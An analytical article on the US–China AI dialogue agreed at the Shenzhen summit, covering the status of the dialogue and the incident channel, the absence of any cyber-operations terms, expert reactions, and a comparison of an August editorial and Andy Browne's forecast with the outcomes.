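Whether the AI dialogue between the United States and China has started depends on what counts as a meeting. It has started in the sense that American and Chinese officials discussed AI before the September summit, and Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries had "begun that important work by establishing a new dialogue", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

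The exchange promised for November may not have taken place, as neither government seems to have announced that it did. On 17 November EconoTimes reported that the governments still hadn't announced a date. A week later, after the leaders had left Shenzhen, Gilad Abiri's opinion article for the Chinese news organisation Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next exchange as set for November.

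The officials may have met privately, or the governments may regard the Shenzhen meeting itself as the exchange. IANS had suggested in September that the fact sheet's deadline pointed to that meeting, and Bessent said in his speech that Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue. But the two presidents also had to discuss farm goods, Iran and Taiwan, so they had only part of an hour for AI, which is no substitute for a day of talks between people who test AI models.

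There is even less evidence that the incident channel works. On 10 November, Bessent said the countries were still establishing it. Since then, neither government seems to have announced that the channel has opened, named the people who answer it, or reported using it.

The lack of reported alerts proves little, but governments can test this sort of arrangement without waiting for a crisis. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow have traditionally exchanged test messages every hour to confirm that the other side is there. An announcement that American and Chinese officials had also exchanged test messages would settle whether their arrangement works.

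### Whether anything covers AI cyber operations

The published AI agreements don't mention cyber operations. The eight Chinese outcomes from September don't refer to hacking, and neither does the AI passage of The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as news organisations quoted it. The closest thing in the Chinese account of Shenzhen is a sentence about working together against telecommunications and online fraud, which concerns crime rather than governments attacking each other.

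In his CNBC interview, Bessent, the American official in charge of the dialogue, cited cyberattacks as a reason to compete. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Three months earlier, the editorial had described a similar fear of American AI in Beijing.

The incident channel and the military memorandum could still help after an accidental break-in, but the principle on military decisions would be much less useful. Stealing files from a Chinese ministry is not a "major military operation", and gaining access to a power grid for possible use years later probably isn't one either. Switching off the grid in a war might be, but the rule would allow that too as long as a person had given the order. Almost everything the editorial warned about could happen without breaking the Shenzhen agreement,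 even as Bessent described it.

The omission is not very surprising, because such a promise would be hard to check. A vague sentence about responsible behaviour in cyberspace might have made the summit look more successful, but it could also have led to years of accusations about who had broken it.

### How experts judged the results

Wang Zichen, deputy secretary-general of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was among the more positive observers. He told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact, military dialogue and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Trump and Xi get on well, but their successors may not, and officials who already know each other can keep a relationship working when the leaders are angry.

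China's government called the dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

Many journalists were less impressed. The Manila Times report *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) described Xi's visit as "marked more by pomp than substance", although Trump spoke of "great strides". The Associated Press reported no major breakthroughs. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) credited the leaders with launching the AI dialogue but listed technology competition among the difficult questions they left unresolved.

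These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because the journalists were mostly assessing what the summit had settled, while Wang was considering what it had started. His argument depends on officials meeting, however. The 2024 talks in Geneva had also looked like a beginning, and the lack of any announced session in November counts against his argument so far.

Abiri accepted that the channel was a good first step but raised a different problem, that a government can report an incident only after something has gone wrong. He wanted the two countries to next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, but thought American policy stood in the way.

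He is right about the limits of reporting. If someone uses a newly released model to shut down a hospital, an alert might help other hospitals protect themselves, but it comes too late for the first one. Testing the model before release might have prevented the attack. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods partly meets Abiri's proposal, but requiring tests would bind American companies, which Trump has refused to accept. LaRoche's complaint would be much easier to address, because the governments could agree on a list of reportable incidents without restricting any developer.

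### How the editorial and Browne compare with the results

The editorial expressed hopes and fears rather than a forecast, but they were specific enough to compare with what happened. Andy Browne of Semafor published a forecast the same day, and it was also specific enough to check.

| Hope, fear or forecast in August | Position in early December |
| --- | --- |
| The editorial hoped for a formal protocol on AI cyber operations | None published |
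| The editorial hoped for a formal protocol on model safety | A dialogue, and an American plan to compare testing methods |
| The editorial said Beijing wanted assurances against AI-driven cyber operations | None published |
| The editorial feared a summit with only more sanctions and bans | Did not happen, though Washington added restrictions outside the summits |
| Browne expected an extension of the trade truce | Extended by two months |
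| Browne expected modest commercial deals | Coal purchases, and tariff cuts agreed but not yet made |
| Browne expected incremental progress on AI safety | A dialogue and an incident channel, neither clearly working yet |

Browne was right on all three points. His AI forecast was easy to get right, since "incremental" covers almost everything between a breakthrough and a collapse. But he correctly judged how little the leaders wanted to risk, and the dialogue they agreed to carries little risk because it has no binding commitments.

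The editorial's fear proved wrong. Washington pursued restrictions and agreements at the same time, whereas the editorial had presented them as alternatives. Sixteen days before Xi arrived, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules. On 24 November Caixin reported in a headline that the United States had put several South-East Asian companies, one of them linked to Alibaba, on an export-control blacklist.

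The leaders still met and talked about AI. Bessent had told his New York audience to have no illusions about the two countries' differences. The administration seems to think it can restrict Chinese AI while cooperating on accidents. Beijing has accepted this so far, perhaps because an AI incident could hurt China regardless of which chips its companies are allowed to buy.

The editorial also warned that a summit without protocols would "miss a vital window". It is too early to say whether the leaders have missed it. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the tariff cuts and the expiring truce will probably take much of their time. They could improve the AI agreement considerably without negotiating a protocol, by announcing who answers the incident channel, publishing a few examples of what those people should report, and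 writing down what they agreed about military decisions.
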